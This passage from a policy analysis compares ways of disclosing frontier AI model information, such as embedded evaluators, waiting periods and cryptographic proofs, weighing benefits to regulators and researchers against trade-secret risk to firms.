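| Embedded evaluators | Learn only what the evaluators publish | Get a checked account, if evaluators may report to them | Get conclusions, and perhaps some of the evidence | Low if redactions are wide, higher if they are narrow |
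| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Learn nothing directly | Get time to examine the model | Learn nothing directly | None from disclosure, but research slows down |
| Public release for 90 days first | Can study and imitate the released version | Can test it and see users' complaints | Can test it independently | High |
| Cryptographic proofs and site monitoring | Learn little | Can check a company's records | Can trust published scores more | Low if inspectors keep what they see secret |

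Detailed reports and embedded evaluators give regulators the most information with the least risk to the firm's trade secrets, and they work best together. Evaluators can use the reports to decide what to check, and their presence makes it riskier for the firm to leave something out. A waiting period gives regulators time to act on the findings.

Any arrangement that keeps the evidence confidential is worse for researchers. Patel's amendment would help them most, but it would help competitors almost as much. Delayed publication might be a reasonable compromise. Charnock and colleagues suggest a short delay for information about how internal models are related to public ones, and a law could apply a longer delay to test scores and computing shares. At the current pace of AI development, a rival could learn little about a company's latest model from year-old figures, but an economist could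 still use them to study how quickly AI had taken over the work.
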